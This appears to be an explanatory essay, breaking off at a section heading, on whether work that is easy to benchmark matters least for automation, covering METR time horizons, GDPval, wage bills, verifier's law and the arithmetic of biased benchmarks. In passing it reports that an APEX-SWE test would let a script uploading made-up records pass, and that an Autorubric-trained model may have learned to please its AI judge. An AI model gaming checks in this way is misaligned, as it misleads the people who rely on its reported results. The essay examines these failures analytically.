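# Are the skills that are easy to benchmark the ones that matter least for automating work? The evidence, and what it means for AI forecasts

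## What it means for work to be easy to benchmark

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so anyone can compare two AI systems on the same tasks or plot the scores of new systems over time. Many forecasts of when AI will take over human work start from plots like these. Each task behind the plots could be written down in full, and a person or program could score the answer at a tolerable price. Plenty of paid work isn't like that, and forecasters disagree about how much this matters.

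Anson Ho, a researcher at the research group Epoch AI, asked in a May 2025 essay for the group why people still write their own emails. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had recently estimated that the best systems could do software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, succeeding half the time, and most emails take less than an hour. Ho went through some real emails and found that an AI system could easily produce fluent text but lacked the information needed to reply. One email was about a possible job, and the reply depended on whether Ho wanted the job and when Ho was free to talk. Another followed up a conversation about a project, of which the system had no record.

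The question is still relevant, but the one-hour figure is out of date. By May 2026, METR's results page carried a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### Fixing a bug and managing a team

Fixing a bug is among the easiest kinds of work to benchmark. For example, someone might file a two-line report that a program crashes when a user types a date in the wrong format. Everything a programmer needs is in the code, the job takes one sitting, and the project already has software tests, small programs that run the code and check its output. A test that failed before the fix should pass after it, and no other test should start failing. This check takes moments and requires no human judgment. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, consists of real cases like this from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing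 Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that SWE-bench gives the AI system a snapshot of the code, uses tests to decide the result, and leaves out code review and deployment.

O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, breaks each job into short task statements. One statement for software developers, on O*NET OnLine, is to modify existing software to correct errors. For their managers, the tasks listed in *Computer and Information Systems Managers*, a careers page that draws on the same database, include recruiting, training and supervising staff, and meeting with other departments to "solicit cooperation and resolve problems".

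Managing a team is hard to turn into a test. The task might be to help a team that has missed two deadlines and has a senior engineer who is thinking of leaving. The context is spread across a year of meetings and grudges, most of which nobody wrote down. The work consists of conversations, and each depends on how the last one went. Whether the manager succeeded becomes clear six months later, if ever, and nobody can rerun those months with a different manager to compare.

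The rules that benchmark builders use to exclude work come close to defining what benchmarks miss. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Remote Labor Index* from real freelance projects. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and removed those that inherently need a team, contact with the client, or a wait before anyone can judge the result (search engine optimisation, for example). This excluded project management, recruiting, coaching and customer service. For the remaining projects, the brief and attached files had to contain everything necessary. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, also supply the full context at the start and exclude tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive tacit knowledge. They acknowledge that working out the context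 is often part of the job.

These rules are sensible, because a test can't compare two AI systems if they meet different clients in different moods. But the rules also limit benchmarks to tasks that have a short written brief, come with all the context, can be done in one sitting, and produce a result that someone can check easily.

None of this makes managing people impossible to grade in principle. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 tasks that test an AI system as a member of a small team. In one type, a senior colleague fixates on a minor problem while the main deadline approaches, and the system has to steer the team back. To make this scorable, they wrote the colleague's lines in advance as a branching script. Other AI models label each of the system's messages, and the label determines which scripted line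 comes next. After three to eight rounds of conversation, a program checks the final state. Scoring one short scene from a manager's week this way takes a lot of setup.

*Amenability to benchmarking* means how cheaply people can turn a kind of work into self-contained tasks and grade the results reliably. Nobody measures it directly. Researchers can instead count the benchmark tasks that exist for a kind of work, a measure called *benchmark effort*. It is an imperfect stand-in because a rich company can pay for tests even when they are expensive.

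Grading accounts for much of the cost of a benchmark. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, sorts them by who or what does the grading. The cheapest option is an automatic grader, a program such as a set of software tests that scores an answer without human judgement. The next cheapest is another AI model, often using a rubric, a list of criteria that experts have written for the task. Human graders are the most expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare pieces of work side by side, and each comparison took more than an hour on average.

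A task can be easy to benchmark even if it is hard to do. Adamczewski's benchmark, MirrorCode, asks an AI system to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. Adamczewski guesses that one of the mid-sized programs would take an experienced engineer several weeks. The result is still simple to mark, because the new program either produces the same output as the old one or doesn't. A newsletter article takes less work but is far harder to mark. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Ho describes writing as a fuzzy task, meaning that it is hard to define what counts as good, and argues that benchmark builders have mostly focused on what is easy to measure.

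METR uses *messiness* to mean what clean tests leave out, such as unclear goals, scattered information, other people, and surroundings that change during the work. Its researchers listed 16 such factors and score a task by counting how many apply.

### Saturation and time horizon

When the leading AI systems get nearly everything right on a benchmark, their scores are too close together to show which system is better, and the benchmark is *saturated*. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023 that took about two years to saturate, which is a long time for a benchmark. A saturated benchmark still shows that AI systems can do tasks of that kind, but measuring further progress requires a harder one.

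*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, a measure of AI ability that rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. METR estimates this by timing people on the tasks and fitting a curve to the system's successes and failures. The scale has no upper limit, so the measure can in theory still be used after systems master any one set of tasks, but in practice someone has to supply tasks that are long enough.

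The figure is often misread as the length of time an AI system can work unattended, but AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do whatever a professional does in a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead compares AI to a new hire or outside contractor who knows nothing about the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic graders. They are also all self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration (METR, 2026).

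### What the work is worth

To ask whether easily benchmarked work matters less, one needs a measure of mattering, and there are several. The simplest is employment, the number of people who do the work. The usual one is the *wage bill*, the number of workers times their pay. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, use both. For a field such as law or management they add up, over its occupations,

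wage bill = sum of (workers in the occupation × typical salary).

The choice makes a large difference. The table covers five US occupations in May 2025. Head counts and pay come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), except the aides' pay, which comes from the same agency's *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025* (2026). The last column multiplies head count by pay.

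| Occupation | Workers (millions) | Mean annual pay | Wage bill (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 | $36,120 | $155 |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.9 | $32,150 | $125 |
| General and operations managers | 3.5 | $134,940 | $473 |
| Registered nurses | 3.4 | $101,420 | $345 |
| Software developers | 1.7 | $148,100 | $250 |

Of the five occupations, software developers rank last in head count, third in total wages and first in pay per person. The true gap between the highest and lowest figures in the last column is probably wider than shown, because the annual figures for hourly workers assume a full-time year of 2,080 hours, which overstates what part-time workers earn.

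Researchers use O*NET to break such figures down from whole occupations to the work people do in them. The database has more than 900 occupation profiles and links over 19,000 task statements to 41 broad activities, such as getting information or working with computers. It also rates how important each activity is to each job. Wang and colleagues multiply employment by that rating to estimate a skill's weight in the whole labour market, but they warn that the result is not a count of people using the skill on a given day. The database is poorly suited to some purposes. Mazeika and colleagues preferred Upwork's own categories, arguing that O*NET describes the continuing duties of long-term staff and that entries like reading materials to decide what to do are too general to tell one project from another.

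Single tasks can be valued in two other ways. Patwardhan and colleagues multiply the hours a task takes by the median hourly wage in the occupation. Mazeika and colleagues record what the freelancer earned for the project, or a fair price if there was no sale. The average value was $632.60 and the median was $200. The two methods can give different values for the same work. The freelance projects total about $144,000 for somewhat over 6,000 hours, or at most $24 an hour. Ten hours of work would be worth about $240 at that rate, but about $445 at the median US wage for web developers.

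Anyone who combines tasks into one figure must also choose how to weight them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, weights sectors by their share of GDP and occupations within a sector by head count, because counting wages again would give highly paid jobs extra influence. *JobBench* (2026) selects work that survey respondents said they would like to hand over, rather than using money as the criterion.

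### Four claims

The complaint that benchmarks miss real work usually combines four claims. Each needs different evidence and affects a forecast differently.

COVERAGE is the claim that benchmarks over-represent some work relative to its share of the economy. For example, if half of all benchmark tasks were programming tasks, COVERAGE would hold by head count, because software developers make up about 1% of US employees. Wang and colleagues argue for a strong version, in which benchmark builders choose work because its instructions are easy to write and its answers are easy to verify, rather than because it employs many people or involves a lot of money.

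A second claim, VALUE, is that skills which are easy to benchmark are worth less. It would hold if fixing well-described bugs paid badly and deciding what software to build paid well. The answer can depend on whether value is measured by pay per worker or by total wages. In the table, developers each earn more than general managers, but the managers' total wages are nearly twice as large. The answer also depends on which occupations are compared. Ho notes that software engineers are both more numerous and better paid than writers, whose work is harder to grade.

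PROGRESS is the claim that AI improves faster on work that is easy to benchmark. Suppose the longest bug fix that AI can handle doubles in length every six months, while the longest management assignment it can handle takes a year to double. Then AI shows *slower growth* on management, which is harder to grade, and falls further behind the benchmark there every year.

SCORE is about the difference between passing a test and producing something usable. Hua and colleagues describe a task in the software benchmark APEX-SWE that requires a script to upload a file of user records. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place. None compares the uploaded records with the originals, so a script that uploads made-up records can pass.

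Any one of these can be true without the others. Imagine an economy with two jobs, debugging and managing, equal in numbers and pay. Suppose nine-tenths of benchmark tasks are about debugging, but AI improves equally fast at both jobs and its passing answers are good. Then only COVERAGE holds, and a forecaster who looks only at debugging will also be right about managing. Now change the example so that benchmarks have as many management tasks as debugging tasks, and AI improves twice as fast at debugging. Then only PROGRESS holds, and a forecaster who averages the two trends will expect management to be automated sooner than it will be.

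VALUE is the only true claim if debugging pays half as much as the other job, the benchmark tasks are divided in proportion to the wage bills, and AI advances at the same speed in both jobs. The lower pay changes how much money is at stake when AI automates debugging, but not the date when that happens. SCORE is the only true claim if pay, coverage and speed are equal in both jobs, but a third of the answers that pass are useless, in both jobs and in every year. The gap is then a *constant discount*: AI does worse on real work by a fixed factor but improves at the same rate, so the forecaster gets the rate of improvement right but overestimates the level of performance.

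## Theory: why ease of measurement and economic value might diverge or coincide

Some theories suggest that the work that is easiest to benchmark differs from the work that matters most, and others suggest that the two overlap. Most of these theories apply to only one or two of the four claims, and several lead to testable predictions.

### Cheap checking helps training as well as testing

AI companies train their models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Training takes thousands of attempts or more, so scoring has to be inexpensive, and a program that can grade a benchmark can usually grade these attempts too. If work can be checked quickly and reliably, researchers can write benchmarks for it and companies can train on it at scale, so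 AI should improve at it faster than at work that is harder to check.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei proposes "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with real quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Writing an answer key or a set of software tests in advance can make every later check take almost no effort.

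Recent history fits the law. According to an Epoch AI newsletter on training environments, the current wave of reinforcement learning began with OpenAI's o1, which learned from maths and coding problems with verifiable answers, and companies later widened the range of tasks. In February 2026, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* still described creative writing and brainstorming as an open challenge because there is nothing to verify answers against. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that if people can specify a task precisely enough to benchmark it, they can also optimise for it.

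Wei's own evidence is weaker. Wei writes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore includes hardly any hard-to-verify tasks, so it can't show that AI would have improved more slowly on them.

Verifier's law mainly supports PROGRESS. It also supports COVERAGE, because tasks that are easy to check attract benchmark builders. It supports SCORE wherever the check is incomplete. For instance, training on the APEX-SWE file-upload task would reward made-up records. It gives no support to VALUE, because work that is easy to check can be valuable. One of Wei's examples of such work is the code for a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write.

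Training on checkable tasks might also make AI better at work that is hard to check. If AI improved equally fast at both, that would count against the law. Ho's impression, in the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, is that the reasoning abilities trained this way help more with maths than with writing. Ho reports something close to equal progress for computer use, meaning tasks in which AI operates a screen as a person would. METR's time horizons for these tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures, but they have grown at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year, so the gap looks like a constant factor. This only partly tests the law, because programs can check many computer-use tasks too.

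### Rewarding the part that someone can measure

Economists studied a similar problem long before language models. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so few employment contracts tie pay to results, even where results are easy to measure. One of their examples is a debate over paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

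Their simplest version concerns a contractor who is remodelling a house. The contractor divides working time between finishing on schedule, which the owner can measure, and careful work, which the owner can't. The owner pays

pay = fixed sum + α × measured performance.

The contractor will work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total hours. If the bonus α is above zero, the contractor earns more by moving hours from careful work to speed, and the work gets no more tiring, so the contractor stops doing careful work altogether. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without any care is worthless however early it ends. If α is zero, the contractor has no reason to favour either activity and will follow the owner's wishes. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though the owner could measure punctuality perfectly.

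This depends on the two activities competing for effort. In a more general version, where the worker does some of both, the best bonus is proportional to

B(measured) − B(unmeasured) × k.

Each B is the value to the employer of slightly more effort on that activity, and *k* describes how effort on one activity affects the cost of effort on the other. Suppose both values are 10. If the activities compete (*k* = 0.5), the expression equals 5. If effort on one makes the other easier (*k* = −0.5), it equals 15, and the employer should reward the measured activity more strongly than if the unmeasured one did not exist.

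In AI, the developer corresponds to the contractor and the benchmark score to the schedule. Researchers and computing power devoted to coding aren't available for management skills, so the two compete for resources, but a better general model improves both. The theory supports PROGRESS only to the extent that this competition outweighs the shared benefit. It also supports SCORE, because a developer can raise a score without raising the underlying ability. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test, and benchmark answers in training data have much the same effect. On VALUE, the contractor model assumes that the unmeasured activity is essential, without evidence that it is in any particular job.

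Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, applied the theory to benchmark scoring. In their model, a designer decides how much each test item counts, and a developer then invests wherever the weighted score responds best. For a single item, the best weight is

weight = w × x / (x + r × s),

where *w* is the social value of improvement, *x* is how readily effort produces it, *s* is the noise in the result, and *r* is the developer's dislike of risk. Take two items of equal value, *w* = 1. If *x* is 3 and *r* × *s* is 1, the weight is 0.75. Swap those two numbers and it falls to 0.25. So even a designer who cared only about social value would give less weight to work that is noisy to grade, and some of the imbalance behind COVERAGE could survive the best intentions.

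Haupt and colleagues then audited a standard collection of short-answer tests. They matched the items to broad work activities from O*NET and used a survey of 1,500 workers to see where people wanted AI. Only 6% of the weight in the automation part of the audit fell on activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance. In one comparison, each of the 52 maths items matched what workers wanted less closely than at least one general-knowledge item did. Items that were cheapest to improve through *pretraining*, the initial training on huge amounts of text, cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those that responded best to *fine-tuning* on worked examples. Counting all items equally would push a developer towards the items that respond best to fine-tuning.

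The audit measures what workers want, so it can't establish value in the sense of wages. It also relied on small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, and did not observe how any company spent its budget. A better test would follow AI systems after a new benchmark becomes popular. If the skills it covers start improving faster while others slow down, developers are shifting effort toward them. If all skills improve at similar rates, the theory matters little in practice.

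### Benchmarks from a time when AI did no useful work

In 2025 Epoch AI offered a historical explanation for the divergence that involves no bad incentives. Around 2016, researchers seldom thought of language models as candidates for paid work. They wanted simple, cheap tests that would separate one weak system from another, and a crude proxy for real work was good enough. AI then improved faster than they expected, which left the field with tests that nobody had designed to resemble jobs. In an older case, some researchers treated chess as a good proxy for general intelligence, as Ho notes in the email essay for Epoch AI, but computers mastered it decades before they could write a usable paragraph.

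If this is right, COVERAGE is left over from when AI was too weak for realistic tests to be informative, and coverage should improve once AI is strong enough. It has improved somewhat, since GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both appeared in 2025. Writing for Epoch AI, Burnham calls the classic recipe for benchmarks obsolete. That recipe combined text-only questions, easy grading, short tasks and subjects in which human experts still beat AI. Burnham adds that relaxing any of these takes more time and money.

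But the newer tests kept many of the old restrictions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can do whole digital jobs. Their designers were trying to capture economic value, so low expectations of AI can't explain what the tests left out. Ho's more recent explanation is that benchmarks have to run automatically, quickly and often, which rules out messy tasks. Low expectations probably explain the exam-like tests of the past, but the difficulty of checking messy work better explains what is missing now.

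### Tacit knowledge and Moravec's paradox

*Tacit knowledge* is what people know but can't easily put into words. Nobody can include it in a task brief, so benchmarks leave out work that depends on it. It is also largely absent from the text that AI learns from, so AI should be slower to acquire it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give the example of a lawyer judging how an established doctrine applies to facts with no direct precedent. The context missing from Ho's emails is a more ordinary case, because people could have written it down but didn't. Supplying it might mean recording people's conversations, which would raise privacy problems.

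The argument supports COVERAGE and PROGRESS, but it supports VALUE only if the knowledge is also scarce. A home health aide may know how to get a frightened person out of bed safely but would struggle to explain it fully, and the job is still poorly paid.

Esposito and Zhang provide some evidence on pay for scarce judgement, using data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training and evaluation work through the platform micro1. On average, this work paid 15 to 25% more per hour than their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. In law, the premium was concentrated in statutory interpretation and novel precedents.

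This modestly supports VALUE, but the platform paid these experts to turn their judgement into something AI developers could use for training and testing. The most valuable tacit knowledge may therefore be the first that people pay to have written down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls the experts' situation the "Codifier's Curse", because professionals have good reason to sell their tacit knowledge as training data but help to train their replacements by doing so.

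Moravec's paradox is a related idea with different consequences. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving draw on about a billion years of evolution, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems difficult only because people are still bad at it.

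If the paradox holds, it counts against VALUE when value means pay per worker, although people often cite it as a reason to distrust benchmarks. Skills that nearly everyone has are seldom well paid, while programming and advanced maths are. If value means total wages, the paradox could instead support VALUE, because so many people work with their eyes and hands.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a broad sample of tasks, each rated for difficulty to people and to AI. Researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the selection itself produces a negative relationship between the two ratings. Benchmark builders similarly avoid saturated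 tasks and tasks that no system can do. Narayanan also points to computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, where AI improved dramatically around 2012.

Narayanan's alternative explanation depends on verification. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but nobody can give instant, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. If that explanation is right, Moravec's paradox adds little to verifier's law. Tasks that people find easy and that are also easy to check would test the two ideas against each other, because Moravec's paradox implies that AI will struggle with them and verifier's law implies that it will not.

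### Valuable work attracts money for tests

Benchmark builders also respond to money. In a field where total wages are high, AI that can do the work is worth a lot, so companies have reason to pay for tests and expert graders even when grading is expensive. If this is right, benchmark effort should follow total wages, and both COVERAGE and VALUE should weaken over time.

GDPval (Patwardhan et al.), for example, covers the highest-earning knowledge occupations in sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. There is also plenty of money for training tasks. Press reports from September 2025, cited by Epoch AI, said Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments.

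Ho uses the same reasoning to explain why AI companies care more about coding than writing. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and around 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of roughly $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives about $226 billion for software engineering and $25 billion for writing, a ninefold difference. But coding is also far easier to check than writing, so the comparison doesn't show whether companies favor coding because it is worth more or because it is easier to grade.

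Management can show whether high pay is enough to attract benchmark builders, because it pays well and is hard to grade. If pay were enough, they would have built many benchmarks for it. But *ORQA* (2026) notes that mapping studies have found a strong bias towards computing and maths occupations in benchmarks for AI agents. Patwardhan and colleagues restricted GDPval to occupations whose tasks are mostly digital, so they selected for economic value only within the range of work they could test.

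Esposito and Zhang conclude that private builders will invest too little in public benchmarks, because competitors, regulators and customers also benefit and whoever pays captures only part of the value. A company that keeps its tests private avoids some of this problem, but then outside forecasters can't see the results. Spending on a valuable field could therefore speed up AI progress there without producing a public trend line.

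### Work that firms already specify and check

A firm that hires a contractor has to describe the job and decide whether the result is acceptable, so some well-paid work already resembles a benchmark task. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that contracts for commercial buildings often include incentives for finishing on time, whereas contracts for home remodelling rarely do. They argue that this is because commercial construction is more standardised, which lets buyers specify and monitor quality. Commercial construction is also valuable, so work can be both easy to audit and valuable, contrary to VALUE.

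Automation may also start with work that is easy to check. Catalini and colleagues separate the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying the result, and note that early AI products spread where people could judge the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. If so, benchmark trends could predict early automation fairly well but later automation poorly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which found that the difficulty of measuring each salesperson's sales best predicted that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent representatives. Firms tend to contract out the work they can measure and keep the rest in-house on fixed pay. The Remote Labor Index samples only contracted-out work, while most workers are employees.

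If VALUE were true, contracted-out work would pay consistently less than comparable work that firms keep in-house. The low hourly pay on the Remote Labor Index projects seems to fit, but it is weak evidence about ease of checking because freelancers on Upwork compete with people in countries where wages are much lower.

AI may also change wages. Catalini and colleagues predict that as AI takes over measurable work, pay for it will fall towards the cost of computing, and income will shift to people who do unmeasured work or take responsibility for AI's output. If so, VALUE could be false today and automation could later make it true. The prediction comes from a model and no wage data supports it yet, but it is a good reason to measure value with wages from before AI affected them.

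### Better AI graders and scarce experts

The range of work that is easy to grade is growing, because experts can write a rubric once and an AI model can then apply it to thousands of answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that combining rubric scores for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones worked better than either alone. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) applies the approach to document searches in financial services, where only specialists can tell whether a reworded query is good and they have too little time to grade many of them. The method turns a small, fixed amount of their judgement into a training signal.

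Using an AI judge instead of experts to grade answers can save a great deal of time and money. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a small model on 80% of a set of 402 prompts, which had an average of about seven expert-written criteria each. Over five passes, with eight attempts per prompt, an AI judge graded nearly 13,000 answers for about $12. If an expert had needed an hour per answer, the grading would have taken one person six years of full-time work.

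The gain was less impressive, with the average score rising from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third and then falling. A check with a different AI judge pointed in the same direction but was inconclusive, so the experiment can't rule out that the model partly learned to produce what its judge scores highly. Catalini and colleagues expect this problem to spread, because AI systems that check each other may share blind spots and create false confidence. AI graders could therefore weaken COVERAGE and PROGRESS while making SCORE worse. The case for AI graders would fail if AI judges kept reporting gains that human experts could not see in blind comparisons.

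Experts still have to write the rubrics, and Esposito and Zhang argue that the necessary experts are becoming scarce. As AI improves, only the hardest questions separate the leading systems, and few people can write them. In their model, the cost of a new question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) cites FrontierMath, a set of a few hundred advanced maths problems that reportedly took research mathematicians months to write. Programs can generate new problems, but only in fields with formal rules.

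Esposito and Zhang assume the steep rise in cost in their model, and their pay data give it only limited support. A premium of 28 percentage points is small next to a budget of $1 billion. The premium may understate the problem, because it leaves out experts who declined the work at that price, and nobody can train new ones quickly. But the shortage mainly affects tests meant to rank the best systems at the limits of human expertise. To test whether AI can do routine accounting, a benchmark builder needs competent accountants, and there are many of them. The builder can't easily reproduce the year of meetings and personal conflicts behind a manager's decision, and neither a better AI grader nor a more eminent expert would make that cheap to do.

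## How a biased sample of tasks distorts a trend line

Benchmarks will probably continue to include more debugging than management, because management is so hard to turn into tests. How much this misleads forecasters is largely a matter of arithmetic, and by that arithmetic benchmarks are less misleading than critics usually suggest.

### When over-representation matters

We can divide all paid work into kinds of task. For each kind, let *v* be its share of total value (measured by wages, say), *b* its share of benchmark tasks, and *p* the percentage of tasks of that kind that AI completes. The ratio *r* = *b*/*v* measures how over-represented that kind is in benchmarks. If debugging accounts for 2% of wages and 20% of benchmark tasks, its *r* is 10.

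A benchmark average weights each *p* by *b*, while an average for the whole economy would weight it by *v*. The difference is

benchmark average − economy average = sum of (b × p) − sum of (v × p).

Since *b* = *v* × *r*, the sum of *b* × *p* is the value-weighted average of *r* × *p*. The value-weighted average of *r* is exactly 1, because the benchmark shares add up to 1. An average of products minus the product of the averages is a covariance, so

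benchmark average − economy average = value-weighted covariance of r and p.

This covariance is positive if AI tends to do better on the work that benchmarks over-represent, and zero if AI's performance is unrelated to how over-represented the work is. The result holds for any numbers, as long as every kind of task in the benchmark has some economic value.

Suppose easily graded tasks account for 20% of the value of all work but 90% of benchmark items, and AI scores 80 on them and 30 on everything else. The benchmark average is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75. The average weighted by economic value is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40. Anyone who reads the 75 as the share of valuable work that AI can do overestimates it by 35 points.

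If AI instead scores 50 on both kinds of task, both averages are 50, even though the easily graded tasks still have a fifth of the value and nine-tenths of the items. So COVERAGE and VALUE can both be true without distorting a forecast. They distort it when AI is also better at the kind of task that benchmarks over-represent.

The first example has only two kinds of task, so *r* and *p* are perfectly correlated. Real work includes many kinds of task, and the correlation is presumably weaker. If it were 0.3, with the same spread in *r* and *p*, the error would be 10.5 points instead of 35.

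A biased sample can also make AI look less capable than it is. As Esposito and Zhang describe, improving models master a benchmark's easiest items first, and builders have to keep replacing them with harder ones. This lowers *r* for the work that AI does best. In the extreme case, a benchmark contains only tasks that AI fails, so the average score is zero however much of the economy's work AI can do. A low score on a new, difficult benchmark is therefore no more reliable a guide to automation than a high score on an old one.

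A forecaster who knows the value shares can correct the bias by reweighting the scores, which gives the right answer of 40 in the example. But the benchmark must include at least a few tasks of every kind, because where *b* is zero there is no score to reweight. The nine benchmarks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, which METR calls the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

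Reweighting doesn't help with SCORE either. If a third of the answers that pass are useless, the economy average in the example falls from 40 to about 27. The benchmark is then 48 points too high, 35 because of the choice of tasks and 13 because of the grading.

### From levels to slopes

Forecasters usually care more about how fast a score is rising than about the score itself. If the task shares stay fixed, the same formula applies to yearly gains:

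benchmark trend − economy trend = value-weighted covariance of r and the yearly gain in p.

A biased sample of tasks distorts the slope of the trend line only if AI improves at different rates on the two kinds of task. If AI gains 5 points a year on both kinds in the example, both averages rise by 5 points a year. The benchmark is still 35 points above the economy average, but its slope is right. If AI instead gains 10 points a year on the easily graded tasks and 2 on the rest, the benchmark rises by 9.2 points a year and the economy average by 3.6.

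Once AI scores 100 on the easily graded tasks, the error reverses and the benchmark understates progress, because only a tenth of it can still improve. If AI then gains 5 points a year on everything else, the benchmark rises by half a point a year while the average across the economy rises by 4. On a chart of benchmark scores, AI progress would appear to have nearly stopped.

In practice the task shares change, because benchmark builders add harder tasks to avoid saturation. In January, after enlarging its task set, METR (2026) checked how the change had affected its own trend. It had not rerun the models from before 2023, so it combined their old estimates with new estimates for later models. The doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was 196 days, the same as before. METR still considers the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

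The mix of tasks changed again in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at those that need judgment. Such tasks make a benchmark more realistic, but adding them can also bend the trend line even when nothing about AI has changed.

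### A fixed delay or a growing one

Time horizons grow exponentially, so a gap between benchmarks and real work translates into a delay. Suppose the horizon on benchmark tasks doubles every *d* years, and the horizon on real work is always *k* times shorter. Real work then needs log₂(*k*) extra doublings to reach any given length:

delay = d × log₂(k).

An eightfold discount, for example, sets the trend back three doublings. METR found horizons for computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, which is a lag of 2.7 to 3.3 years at two doublings a year. METR put the lag at about two years, roughly what a 50-fold gap and a four-month doubling time imply.

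So even a hundredfold discount delays the forecast by only a few years, and by less if progress speeds up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on easily measured tasks. If AI also improved twice as fast at real work, the delay would shrink from 2.7 to 3.3 years to 1.3 to 1.7 years. If progress sped up only on easily measured tasks, *k* would start to grow.

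If the real-work horizon grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon, the lag between them increases over time. Suppose both start at one hour, a round number well below what the best systems manage today, and the benchmark horizon doubles every six months while the real-work horizon doubles every twelve. The benchmark horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, after 3.7 years. The real-work horizon is then only about 13 hours, and it doesn't reach 160 until year 7.3.

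The table compares this with a constant discount of 50. It gives the number of years until AI reaches each task length, starting from a one-hour horizon on benchmark tasks.

| Task length | Benchmark tasks, doubling every 6 months | Real work with a constant discount of 50 | Real work with no initial gap, doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 40 hours | 2.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
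| 160 hours | 3.7 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| 2,000 hours | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.0 |

The constant discount causes the longer delay for a day's work, but slower growth causes the longer delay for a month's work, even though it starts with no gap. Forecasts for long tasks therefore depend more on whether the gap is growing than on its exact size today.

### Is messiness a fixed tax?

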